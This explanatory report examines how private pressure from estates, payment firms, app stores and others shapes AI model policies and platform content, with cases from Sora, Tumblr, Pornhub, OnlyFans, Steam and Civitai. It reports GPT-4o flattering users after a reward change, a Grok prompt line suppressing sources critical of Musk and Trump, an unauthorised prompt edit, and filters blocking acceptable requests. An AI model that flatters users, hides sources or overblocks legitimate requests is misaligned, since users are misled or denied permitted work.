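# How private pressure, rather than public law, sets what AI models will and won't do

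## How an AI model's behavior is set, and who can put pressure on it

A model behavior policy is the set of rules, written down or built into the software, that determine what a deployed AI system will produce, refuse or do. The company that develops a model normally makes these rules, and legislatures and regulators can override them. Other private parties also shape them, because a card processor can stop handling a developer's payments, an app store can drop its app, and a film studio can sue it. Private pressure is a demand from a party not acting as lawmaker or regulator, backed by the power to sue or to withhold money, distribution, insurance, business or permission.

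Private pressure can work much faster than legislation. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched the Sora app, which turns written prompts into short videos. Users soon made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police. King's estate complained, and about three weeks after the launch OpenAI blocked all videos of King, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*.

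The NO FAKES Act in Congress would address the same problem by giving every individual a federal property right in their own voice and likeness, enforceable against unauthorized AI replicas. Senators circulated a draft in 2023, and Akin's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Build on Previous Digital Replicas Efforts* (2024) records the bill's formal introduction on July 31, 2024. It failed, was reintroduced in 2025, failed again, and was reintroduced on May 20, 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it that June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill letting people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

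The comparison makes the private route look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI's block covered one man in one app, while the bill would cover everyone. The slower route also produced a way for people to contest the removal of their material, which open-internet groups had said earlier drafts lacked. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) explains that the 2026 version lets the person who posted a video dispute its removal, and that the platform may then restore it after at least 14 days unless the claimant sues. Public authorities can also act quickly when they already have a law to use. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) recounts that Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline there in March 2023.

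### Where developers change behavior

Of the ways to set a model's behavior, training has the deepest effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The developer takes a base model, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The model's behavior depends on which signals the developer chooses and how heavily it weights each one. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of its GPT-4o model. Together with other changes, this signal seems to have led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger.

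The episode is a fair guide to how this layer changes under pressure. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training, so updates normally come every few months. Outsiders see little of this process. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April update, and it later conceded that it had put too little in the release notes. Its published document of intended behavior, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged flattery, but the model flattered people anyway, so a published rule is weak evidence of what a model does. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly, in about 24 hours, because it still had the previous version. A developer with no acceptable earlier version would have to train again.

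The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the model's flattery, then began restoring the old model on Monday. The public can inspect a system prompt only if the developer allows it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let users see the prompts of its chatbot Grok, and in February 2025 they spotted a line telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's Igor Babuschkin told users the company had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. That May, someone got around xAI's code review and changed the prompt at 3:15 in the morning, making Grok give a set response on a political topic. xAI then began posting its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to a company statement published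 by VentureBeat.

Filters are separate programs that screen a user's request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user receives it. A developer can tighten or loosen a filter without changing the model, but filters tend to block acceptable requests too. Eight days after Sora's launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that users were struggling to generate anything without a violation error, even with public-domain characters. Users can see that the product has refused their request, but they usually have to guess which rule it applied.

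The usage policy, the developer's published terms on what customers may use a model for, is the easiest layer to read and rewrite. By itself, it doesn't affect what the model can do. It has practical effect when the developer enforces it by suspending accounts or building a filter that blocks prohibited uses.

A developer can also withdraw a feature. In May 2024, OpenAI pulled a ChatGPT voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson after she objected. Everyone who used a withdrawn feature notices at once, and the developer can switch it back on.

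The bluntest step is to remove a hosted model, one that a company keeps on its servers for others to run or download. The host can delete it in minutes and restore it just as fast. But copies that people have already downloaded will keep working, and the activity may move to another site or tool, which is called displacement.

A developer who has only days to satisfy an angry outsider will probably add a filter, change the prompt, or switch off the model or a feature, because retraining takes too long. If so, changes made under private pressure will tend to be crude and easy to undo once the pressure ends.

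### Who can press, and with what

Seven kinds of party recur in disputes over AI products. Their means of pressure include legal claims and refusals to do business.

| Party | Lever | What the developer stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rightsholders, such as studios, authors and estates | A lawsuit, or refusal of a license | Damages, and access to the material |
| Payment firms | Ending card payments | Revenue from every product, including those nobody objects to |
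| App stores | Removing the app, as Apple threatened to do with Grok | Reach on phones |
| Investors | Withholding capital or attaching conditions | Money to train and run models |
| Insurers | Higher premiums, refusal of cover, or an exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy) | Protection against large claims |
| Large customers | Contract terms, or taking their business elsewhere | Sales |
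| Sites that AI agents visit on a user's behalf | Blocking the agent, or suing its developer | The agent's usefulness |

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) examines several of these levers, along with auditing, and argues that they should complement regulation. Its model for how insurers can steer clients is cyber insurance, where insurers charge less to firms with good security and turn away those with too little. Customers also have leverage. AI providers have offered them unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep up sales.

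Tomei and colleagues express the value of a risky investment as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) its standard deviation (how widely the outcomes vary) and λ the decision-maker's aversion to risk. They apply the formula to investment in AI, but it also helps to explain why a threat can work when nobody carries it out. Suppose a feature earns a developer $10 million a year with a standard deviation of $2 million, and set λ at 1. The feature is worth $8 million. Now a card processor threatens to cut off all the developer's payments over that feature, at a cost of $50 million, and the developer puts the chance of this at one in ten. The expected return drops to $5 million, the standard deviation rises to about $15 million, and the value of the feature falls to roughly minus $10 million. The developer drops a profitable feature over a threat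 it considers probably empty.

The threat is that strong because the processor can put at risk revenue unrelated to the feature. The processor is a chokepoint, a service that a developer cannot easily replace and whose owner can therefore set conditions. The owner needs no statute to do so, because a private company is broadly free to choose its customers and can usually refuse one without a hearing or an explanation. A refusal is a nuisance to a merchant with many suppliers to choose from, but if there are only two or three and they all apply similar conditions, those conditions work much like law.

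The pattern is older than generative AI. In January 2012 millions of people joined an internet blackout against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US bill that would have given owners of intellectual property more power over the internet. The bill's sponsors withdrew it, but *Chokepoints* (Tusikov, 2016) describes how a small group of corporations later implemented much of it through secret handshake agreements. The chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* describes how PayPal, Visa and MasterCard withdrew their services from websites selling counterfeit goods, under agreements with no legal force. The three firms controlled so much of the market that the sites could hardly find substitutes.

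Such power is only partly private. Tusikov found that the US and other governments had tacitly backed the agreements. This comes close to jawboning, in which a government informally presses a private company to restrict someone else's speech or business. The Mercatus Center's *Private Policies and Public Power* argues that when banks spread their preferred policies by threatening to cut off services, part of their power comes from privileges that government granted them.

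### Formal rulemaking as the standard of comparison

Formal rulemaking, in the broad sense, means that a public body makes binding rules under a set procedure, with publication, a chance to comment, stated reasons and court review. American lawyers use the term more narrowly, for a process that includes a hearing (Ballotpedia, *Formal rulemaking*). Agencies make most of their rules through a lighter procedure, called informal or "notice and comment" rulemaking (Justia, *Notice and Comment*). Even that procedure is far more demanding than anything a card processor has to go through.

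The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes how federal agencies make rules. An agency can act only within authority that a statute gives it, so a law like the NO FAKES Act would have to come first. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its reasoning, the important data, its legal authority and usually the full text. Anyone may then comment, typically for 30 to 60 days, or for 180 or more on complex matters. The agency must base its decision on the record, meaning the comments, data and expert opinion it has gathered, and not on how many comments are for or against. When it publishes the final rule, it must answer the major criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives.

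The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for significant rules. People and companies it harms can challenge it in court. Judges can set the rule aside if it is unconstitutional, arbitrary, or beyond the agency's authority, or if the agency skipped the required procedure. To amend or revoke a rule, an agency must go through notice and comment again.

The White House reviews significant rules twice, once before the proposal and once before the final version. Each review can generally take up to 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). The executive order that governs these reviews also recommends at least 60 days for comments. Two full reviews, 60 days of comments and a 60-day delay before the rule takes effect add up to 300 days, not counting drafting or lawsuits. Agencies can move faster if they have "good cause", such as an emergency,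 by issuing a rule that takes effect on publication, but they must state the cause in the rule.

A private demand can be compared with this procedure on legitimacy, transparency and stability. Legitimacy depends on whether the decision-maker had accepted authority over the matter and whether the people affected got a hearing. Transparency depends on whether the public could see both the demand and the resulting rule. Stability depends on whether the rule lasted and whether it changed only for stated reasons.

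The answers are mixed in the King case. State laws give rightsholders a patchwork of publicity rights, so the estate's claim had some legal basis. But the estate and OpenAI settled the matter between themselves, and the resulting block also stopped users who wanted to make respectful clips of King. The process was fairly transparent, since the two parties issued a joint statement acknowledging the request. Stability is harder to judge, because they described the block as a pause while OpenAI strengthened its guardrails.

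### Working out what caused a change

That joint statement is unusual in saying that OpenAI acted "at King, Inc.'s request" (quoted in Graves, 2025, *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*). The request may not be the whole explanation, because the clips had already caused a public backlash. OpenAI also backed the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act, according to the law firm O'Melveny, so the estate may have been asking for something the company was willing to give.

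Companies seldom attribute a change in a model's behavior to a single cause. When OpenAI reversed its copyright policy for Sora 2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, credited feedback from "users, rightsholders, and other interested groups" in *Sora update #1*. That explanation fits almost any account of what happened.

Private demands also get some of their force from public law. A cease-and-desist letter alleges a legal wrong and threatens a lawsuit unless the conduct stops. The letter is not legally binding, so the recipient mainly worries about the possible lawsuit. Days after Sora 2 appeared, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley warned in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits". A developer that gives in to a studio under that threat is responding to both the studio and copyright law.

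A company's own statement is the most direct evidence of why a model's behavior changed, but companies tend to give a convenient explanation. Babuschkin attributed the February change to Grok's prompt to a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". A leaked or released letter is better evidence of the demand itself, including who made it, what they wanted, the deadline and the consequences of refusing, but it cannot show that the recipient would have done nothing without it.

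When a model's behavior changes soon after a demand, the timing suggests that the demand caused the change. This evidence is easy to overrate, because a scandal tends to bring reporters, legislators and nervous business partners in the same week. Timing is more useful for ruling causes out, since a demand made after the change cannot have caused it.

The strongest evidence that pressure caused a change is the company's statement that it did not want the change, because this makes it less likely that the company would have acted anyway. The statement does not show which pressure was decisive when several arrived together. A company losing customers over a new restriction also has an obvious reason to blame its card processor.

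## Earlier platforms: Tumblr, Pornhub, OnlyFans and Steam

Websites and game stores faced this kind of pressure years before AI developers did, mostly over sexual content. Between 2018 and 2025, an app store, card networks and banks pushed four platforms to change what they carried, or to announce that they would. These disputes are old enough to show which changes lasted.

### Tumblr

Tumblr, a blogging site where many artists and writers posted sexual material, disappeared from Apple's App Store on November 16, 2018. Tumblr said a few days later that an audit had found child sexual abuse images on the site. Its filters had missed the images because they were not yet in the industry database used for checking. On December 3 the chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, announced that Tumblr would ban nearly all adult content from December 17. The app was back in the store before the ban took effect.

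Apple probably influenced the timing of Tumblr's ban more than the decision to impose it. Apple had objected to illegal images, and no public record shows it asking Tumblr to ban legal ones. A former engineer told Vox that Tumblr had been working on the ban for about six months and that the App Store trouble only sped it up. Tumblr's owner, Verizon, wanted to sell advertising, which is hard to do next to pornography.

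Tumblr published the new rule and let users appeal when its software flagged a post, but they could not appeal against the rule itself. The software often flagged harmless pictures. Many users left. The analytics firm SimilarWeb estimated that visits fell 29 percent, from 521 million in December 2018 to 370 million in February 2019.

Automattic bought Tumblr from Verizon in 2019 and kept the ban until November 2022, when it readmitted nudity but not depictions of sex. Its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, wrote that year that card companies were hostile to pornography and that a permanent App Store ban would probably force Tumblr to close. He needed to placate disappointed users, but he had not imposed the ban and had little reason to defend it, so his account is better evidence of Apple's power than anything that happened in 2018.

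### Pornhub

On December 4, 2020, the *New York Times* published a column by Nicholas Kristof about child abuse videos on Pornhub. It featured Serena Fleites, who was 13 when she appeared in a sexually explicit video that ended up on the site. Kristof asked why card companies still served Pornhub's parent company, MindGeek. On December 8, Pornhub stopped unverified users from uploading. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site on December 10, and on December 14 Pornhub took down all videos from unverified users. The counter on its search page fell from about 13.5 million videos to 4.7 million by that morning and about 2.9 million later.

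The upload ban came before the card networks cut Pornhub off, so the cut-off can't have caused it, though fear of one may have. The cut-off is a much more plausible cause of the mass removal, which went further than anything Pornhub had offered two days before the cut-off. PayPal had already stopped doing business with MindGeek in 2019, according to the law firm Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025), but no comparable removal followed.

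Pornhub deleted videos based on who had uploaded them rather than what they showed, so it must have removed a great many legal ones. Verified performers kept their videos but lost card payments, and they had no one to appeal to. Visa soon allowed card payments again on MindGeek's sites with studio-made videos, but not on Pornhub. Pornhub kept its verification requirement.

Mastercard then set a general rule for adult sites. In April 2021 it announced that, from October, banks serving these sites would have to certify that each one checked the age and identity of everyone who uploaded or appeared in a video, reviewed material before publication, and resolved complaints within seven business days. Mastercard published the rule and gave six months' notice, which is more than most companies do when they set private rules, but it held no public comment period and no court reviewed the rule. A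 legislature could reasonably have passed the same rule, but could not have applied it, as Mastercard did, to adult sites in every country where people pay with a Mastercard.

### OnlyFans

OnlyFans is a subscription site where creators, many of them sex workers, sell pictures and videos. On August 19, 2021 it announced that it would ban sexually explicit material from October 1, while still allowing nudity. It said it was complying with requests from its banks and payout providers. A few days later its chief executive, Tim Stokely, told the *Financial Times* that BNY Mellon had rejected the company's wire transfers, that Metro Bank had closed its account in 2019, and that JPMorgan Chase closed the accounts of sex workers. On August 25 OnlyFans said it had secured the assurances it needed and suspended the ban, which never took effect.

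Stokely was unusually specific about who applied the pressure, but he was speaking for a company whose creators were furious, and there were other possible explanations. Axios reported that OnlyFans had struggled to attract investors because of its pornography, and the BBC published an investigation of its moderation on the day of the announcement. Stokely denied that Mastercard's new rule had anything to do with the decision, saying OnlyFans already complied with it.

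The pressure on OnlyFans also worked differently from the pressure on Pornhub. Customers could still pay by card, but OnlyFans needed banks to send the money on to creators, and losing that ability would have hurt it nearly as much as losing card payments.

OnlyFans reversed the ban after six days, so the banks' demand was presumably less absolute than the company had first suggested. Neither the requests nor the assurances became public, so it is hard to say more. Creators had no formal way to contest the ban, but they could complain loudly and threaten to leave, which may have been enough to reverse it.

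### How a card network's rule reaches a website

The card networks, Visa and Mastercard, write rules that bind banks. A merchant that wants to take cards needs an acquiring bank, which belongs to the network, collects card payments for merchants and is responsible to the network for what they sell. A payment processor such as Stripe or PayPal usually operates between the bank and the merchant. The merchant signs the processor's terms and may never hear from the network. When the network objects to a sale, it can penalize the acquiring bank, which then pressures the processor, which pressures the merchant.

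Each firm in the chain can add its own restrictions. In January 2024 Stripe added "fetish services" to its list of prohibited businesses and AI-generated content to its banned adult categories, according to a comparison of archived terms in 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*. Stripe then dropped WishTender, a gift-list site popular with sex workers, although the site did not allow nudity. Its users had a few weeks to cash out. Stripe was still processing payments for Civitai, a site whose users made AI-generated pornography, so merchants could learn little from the published rules about whom Stripe would drop.

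The Steam dispute shows how campaigners can put pressure on a platform through payment firms. Since 2018, Valve had tried to carry any game that was legal to distribute on Steam, its online store for PC games. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter to executives at PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and other payment firms about games depicting rape, incest and child sexual abuse. The group wrote to these firms because they had leverage over Valve that it lacked. Within weeks, according to *Mastercard denies pressuring game platforms, Valve tells a different story*, Steam had banned games that broke the rules of its payment processors, card networks and banks, and the smaller store itch.io had hidden its adult games from search.

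Mastercard denied responsibility on August 1, saying it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game platforms. "Put simply, we allow all lawful purchases on our network," it added. PC Gamer called the statement odd because the games were legal in the United States.

Valve answered the same day in a statement to GamingOnLinux (*Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content*, 2025). It said Mastercard had refused its request to talk directly and had instead dealt with the processors and their acquiring banks. The processors brought the complaint to Valve, which replied that its policy was to sell legal games. The processors rejected that, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

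That rule forbids illegal transactions and any transaction that Mastercard, in its sole discretion, thinks "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation". Breaches can lead to fines, audits or loss of service, according to Spilled's *Valve reveals payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions*. The goodwill clause would be unnecessary if Mastercard really allowed every lawful purchase.

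The two companies' accounts can be reconciled. Mastercard may never have judged a single game, and it didn't need to, because a bank that faces a penalty under a vague rule will guess cautiously at what the rule covers. TweakTown's *Mastercard's policies led to adult game censorship* likewise attributes the processors' conduct to fear of losing their own access to Mastercard. The conversations between Mastercard and the banks remain undocumented. Valve was not party to them, so its statement is good evidence of what the processors told Valve but weaker evidence of what Mastercard said.

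Valve later said that in early July PayPal's acquiring bank for certain currencies had abruptly stopped processing Steam transactions, leaving customers in many countries unable to pay with PayPal.

The game designer Naomi Clark said in 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* that Valve removed hundreds of games and few people defended them. Itch.io, by contrast, hid everything that creators or moderators had flagged as sensitive. It has a small staff, and Clark thought it was probably working to a deadline. The hidden games included some with no sexual content, such as *Consume Me*, an award-winning autobiographical game about a teenager's eating disorder. Clark called the result an "extralegal mess with no accountability or transparency".

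Mastercard's rulebook and Valve's new clause are both public, but neither lists what is forbidden. Valve's clause bans whatever the processors currently object to, and a developer whose game disappeared could appeal only to the store, which had not made the decision. Itch.io put free adult games back into search about a week later. It kept the paid ones hidden while it looked for a processor that would accept them, because Stripe had said its banking partners prevented it from doing so.

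### Why payment firms refuse

Payment firms have ordinary commercial reasons to be wary of adult merchants. One is the chargeback, a card payment that the bank reverses after the customer disputes it. Adult sites tend to get many of these, because people use stolen cards to buy digital goods and some customers deny making a purchase once a partner sees the statement. If the merchant can't repay the money, the merchant's acquiring bank has to.

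Chargebacks are a decent reason to charge adult merchants more or hold back part of their revenue, but they don't explain why a processor would object to particular games on a store that sells all kinds. According to Valve, the processors talked about Mastercard's brand. Legal exposure better explains how payment companies treat sites that host users' videos, and Visa has faced that exposure since 2021.

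Fleites sued MindGeek and Visa that June. Her lawyers argued that Visa had profited from the abuse by processing payments for MindGeek while knowing what was on its sites. Visa warned that the claim would "upend the financial and payment industries", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Visa must face claims it profited from Pornhub video of child* (2022). In July 2022 Judge Cormac Carney let part of the case proceed. He held that Visa could be liable even if it had not known of Fleites or her traffickers, according to The Washington Times (2022).

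Six days after the ruling, Visa suspended card payments at TrafficJunky, the MindGeek business that sold advertising on Pornhub. Mastercard did the same, according to Payments Dive. Visa's chief executive, Alfred Kelly, said the court's decision had created new uncertainty about TrafficJunky's role. The cause is much clearer here than in the other cases, because Visa had kept serving TrafficJunky for about twenty months after the *Times* column and stopped within a week of learning that it might have to pay damages.

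The litigation then went back and forth:

- In September 2025 Judge Wesley Hsu, who had taken over the case, dismissed every claim against Visa. As Buchalter explains, Hsu held that continuing a business relationship after warnings is not enough for conspiracy. The plaintiffs had to show that Visa knew of an unlawful aim, agreed to it and meant to further it. Hsu allowed them to rewrite some of the claims.
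- On July 9, 2026 Hsu ruled that Visa must face the rewritten complaint's claims under the federal trafficking statute and California's unfair competition law. He dismissed a separate claim of civil conspiracy for good.
- On July 20 the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) released the investment firm Colbeck Capital Management and its affiliates, whom the plaintiffs had also sued.
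- On July 22 Hsu refused Visa's request to punish the plaintiffs' lawyers for making baseless allegations.

The July 9 ruling came out differently because the plaintiffs had added detail. They now alleged that Visa gave Pornhub preferential treatment despite knowing it hosted widespread illegal content, according to the Daily Journal. Their lawyer, Michael Bowe, said Visa had excused MindGeek from its merchant standards because MindGeek brought in so many transactions. McGrady (2026), in *Court*, quotes Hsu's view that one of the allegations "sufficiently demonstrates conspiracy". At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so they remain unproven. Visa is also a defendant in 14 related cases.

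Even an unproved claim can change what a payment firm will accept. Serving a risky merchant pays only if

F > p × L

where F is the firm's annual income from the merchant, p the chance that a year of service leads to liability, and L the cost if it does. Suppose a network earns $1 million a year from a site, and a lost case would cost it $200 million. It should refuse the site if it puts the risk above 0.5 percent. A network that was 99 percent sure it would never face liability over the site would still turn it away.

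That formula leaves out the refused merchant's losses. A performer who loses her income, or a designer whose game drops out of search, usually has no claim against the network. Because wrongly accepting a site costs the firm money and wrongly refusing one costs it almost nothing, the firm will lean toward refusal even if everyone who works there dislikes censorship.

The July 2026 ruling was based on special treatment, so it leaves payment firms an alternative to refusing merchants. Visa could reduce p by enforcing its standards equally against big and small merchants. But checking a site costs money, and a small site may not earn the network enough to cover it, so refusing small merchants is still cheaper.

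### The political reply

American politicians mostly took up the issue on behalf of other customers. They use "debanking" to mean a financial firm's refusal to serve someone because of their politics, religion or lawful business. President Trump signed an executive order against it on August 7, 2025, less than a month after Steam changed its rules. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls for decisions based on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses" and gives the example of a bank that refused to process ticket payments for a Republican event.

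The order has produced one binding rule so far. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it in April 2026, and it took effect on June 9. It stops the two agencies from criticizing or penalizing a bank over reputation risk, the harm that bad publicity about a customer might do to the bank. It also stops them from pushing banks to close accounts on that ground, according to OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The rule restricts jawboning by bank examiners, but a bank can still drop an embarrassing customer on its own initiative, and the rule doesn't affect Mastercard's clause on goodwill.

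On March 26, 2026, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard, warning them against cutting off law-abiding people who had annoyed "rogue American officials, overzealous activists" or foreign governments. The FTC said that refusing service could break the law if it went against a company's own terms or a customer's reasonable expectations. That would do little for adult businesses, since Stripe's terms openly exclude them. The legal theory is also shaky. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) points out that no court has tested the idea that discrimination is an "unfair" practice under the FTC Act, and that a similar attempt by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau failed in court.

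Adult businesses had some grounds for hope in December 2025, when the OCC's preliminary findings included adult entertainment among the sectors that large banks had restricted (OCC, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OCC Debanking Report May Pave Way to Porn Payments* (2026) suggested that this might open up banking that the industry had long gone without. The OCC's final report, published on October 14, 2026, found that all nine of the largest national banks had debanking policies at some point between 2020 and September 2025. The account in *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) lists oil and gas, coal, firearms, detention facilities, tobacco and digital assets, but not adult entertainment.

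The CFPB then moved against the nine banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warned that limits on the agency's authority could hinder the effort.

The Fair Access to Banking Act would go much further. It covers payment networks as well as banks, and would require them to justify any refusal in writing on the basis of measurable risk, according to PolicyRisk's *Fair Access to Banking Act*. People and businesses refused in breach of the Act could sue for three times their losses, plus legal fees. Large banks that broke the rules could lose access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve and to the network that carries most direct deposits. Mastercard would find it very hard to defend a clause that lets it block a lawful sale at its sole discretion under such a law.

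The Act would also make payment firms liable for wrongful refusal, a risk they don't currently weigh. With Fleites's claims still pending, a network could then be sued for serving a site and also for dropping it. It would have to review individual merchants much more carefully than it does today, and it would probably charge them for the extra work.

None of this is close to happening. Members introduced the bill in both chambers in February 2025, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on fair access in April 2026. The House version was still in committee in July, with 96 sponsors, all Republican, according to LegiScan's *Fair Access to Banking Act* (2025). Unless Congress passes one of the two versions, both will lapse when its session ends in January 2027. The executive order remains in force, but adult businesses are still looking for banks. In November 2026 the National Coalition for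 Sexual Freedom, an advocacy group, published *Payment Processing Options for Adult Businesses* (2026) to help them find financial services.

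## Card processors and the image-model site Civitai

Payment firms were pressing Civitai, a site where people share AI models for making images, over sexual content months before the Steam dispute. Civitai lost its card payments in May 2025 and has since changed the site to fit what card processors will accept. The processors have said almost nothing publicly, but Civitai kept explaining its decisions to its users, so the order of events is unusually clear.

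Justin Maier founded Civitai in 2022, according to LA Weekly. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer's *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024. The site hosts models and runs an image generator, which users pay for with its own currency, called Buzz.

Much of Civitai's library consists of add-ons to image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and modify. The usual kind is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. An image generator stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers, or matrices. The maker of a LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and trains two much smaller ones, B and A, whose product corrects it:

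W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. A LoRA adds two smaller matrices, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000), which together hold only 16,000. It can steer the image generator toward a watercolor style, a cartoon character or a particular woman's face. LoRAs are cheap to make, and their files are small enough that people can easily copy them to another site when one host deletes them.

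### How many models depicted real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers collected the records of every Civitai model that its creator had labeled as depicting a celebrity. An initial check had shown that almost all such models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of real people.

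The team also took 15,349 of the more popular models on Civitai and another large host, Hugging Face, and used each model's name and description to judge whether it was meant to imitate a real person. Of 2,000 deepfake models the team analyzed in detail, 96 percent depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

These figures count tools, and the number of abusive images could be far higher or lower. The researchers never ran the models, for ethical reasons. Someone can use a model of an actress to make an ordinary portrait, though many of the descriptions signaled a sexual purpose. The count also leaves out models that creators didn't label or that people traded privately.

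Civitai already prohibited sexual images of identifiable people but enforced the rule poorly. Ghosh and her colleagues studied 4,847 public requests, made between October 2023 and January 2025, in which users offered Buzz, a site currency that could be bought with real money, for custom work. They confirmed that 323 of these requests sought deepfakes of real people, some of them explicit. A processor handling Civitai's sales therefore had good reason to worry that it was helping to fund deepfakes.

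Reporters and a supplier pressed Civitai over sexual images of celebrities before the card processors did. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes a filter that Civitai added after an investigation by the outlet, to block prompts combining certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. In 404 Media's test, the filter stopped requests for Taylor Swift and Miley Cyrus but still allowed sexual images of other celebrities. OctoML, which supplied Civitai with computing, stopped working with the site. The card processors later won much larger concessions.

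### The ultimatum and the April rules

In October 2025, Civitai (2025) wrote that payment processors had given it an ultimatum that January: "Remove NSFW entirely or lose the ability to process payments." NSFW, "not safe for work", mainly means sexual material. Civitai said the processors weren't asking for better moderation or for less of this material. It didn't name them or publish their message, and when it gave this account it was losing customers and had good reason to blame someone else. Still, what happened in May fits the account well.

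On April 23, Civitai announced a list of new prohibitions, which 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes to pressure from processors. The list covered incest, self-harm, firearms pointed at people, "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis, and fetishes involving urine, vomit, menstruation or diapers. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but it stopped their creators from earning money on them and made the models harder to find.

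These rules are odd for a site with an obvious deepfake problem. Read literally, the firearms rule forbids a still from almost any western, and the hypnosis rule forbids a picture of a stage magician hypnotizing a volunteer. Yet the site kept ordinary pornography and the likenesses of thousands of women who had never agreed to appear there. The list makes more sense as a guess at what card companies find embarrassing than as an attempt to reduce harm. Hypnosis may be on it because a hypnotized person can't consent, but in that case the rule needed to cover only sexual images.

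Civitai blamed scrutiny from "regulators, legislators, and the general public" and said some things had to change for it to keep operating. The processors' list of objections was not public, so a creator could see that Civitai now banned hypnosis but could not tell which company, if any, had objected to it.

### The cut-off and the ban on real people

Civitai lost its card payments despite the new rules. On May 20, the company told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its processor would stop serving it that Friday. The processor stopped on Thursday, a day early and without warning. Civitai said some payment companies treat generative AI sites as high-risk, especially when users can post sexual material, even if it is legal and moderated.

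Users asked why Civitai did not withdraw the April rules if they had failed. Civitai replied that specialist processors, which take on riskier merchants, had required the changes "just to initiate discussions". The company was therefore keeping restrictions that had not satisfied its old processor in the hope of pleasing a new one. The April rules were probably never a response to the January demand, which would explain how they could be narrower.

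In a second notice, *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, Civitai banned every model and image depicting a real person. It said it had to meet this further demand to continue talks with its prospective partners, and had to finish the removal that week. The ban applied to celebrities and private individuals "regardless of context or rating", so it covered fully clothed portraits as well as pornography. It also covered fan art of Indiana Jones if he looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai made no exception for people who had agreed to the use of their likeness, although it said it was working on ways to verify consent that might let some models return.

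Civitai gave two reasons for its ban on content depicting real people: pressure from its payment partners and the law, specifically the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had signed that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* adds a third cause, 404 Media's own reporting on the site. All three may have contributed, but the details of the ban point mostly to the payment partners. A law about intimate images gives a site no reason to delete a PG-rated picture of Harrison Ford, and only the payment talks had a deadline that week.

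A ban this wide was also the easiest rule for a processor to ask for. Mastercard's 2021 rule for adult sites let them keep their videos if they checked the identity of everyone who appeared. A similar rule for AI models would have required someone to check whether the people depicted in tens of thousands of files had consented. Deleting all the files avoids that work, and the artists lose income rather than the processor.

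### Doing without cards

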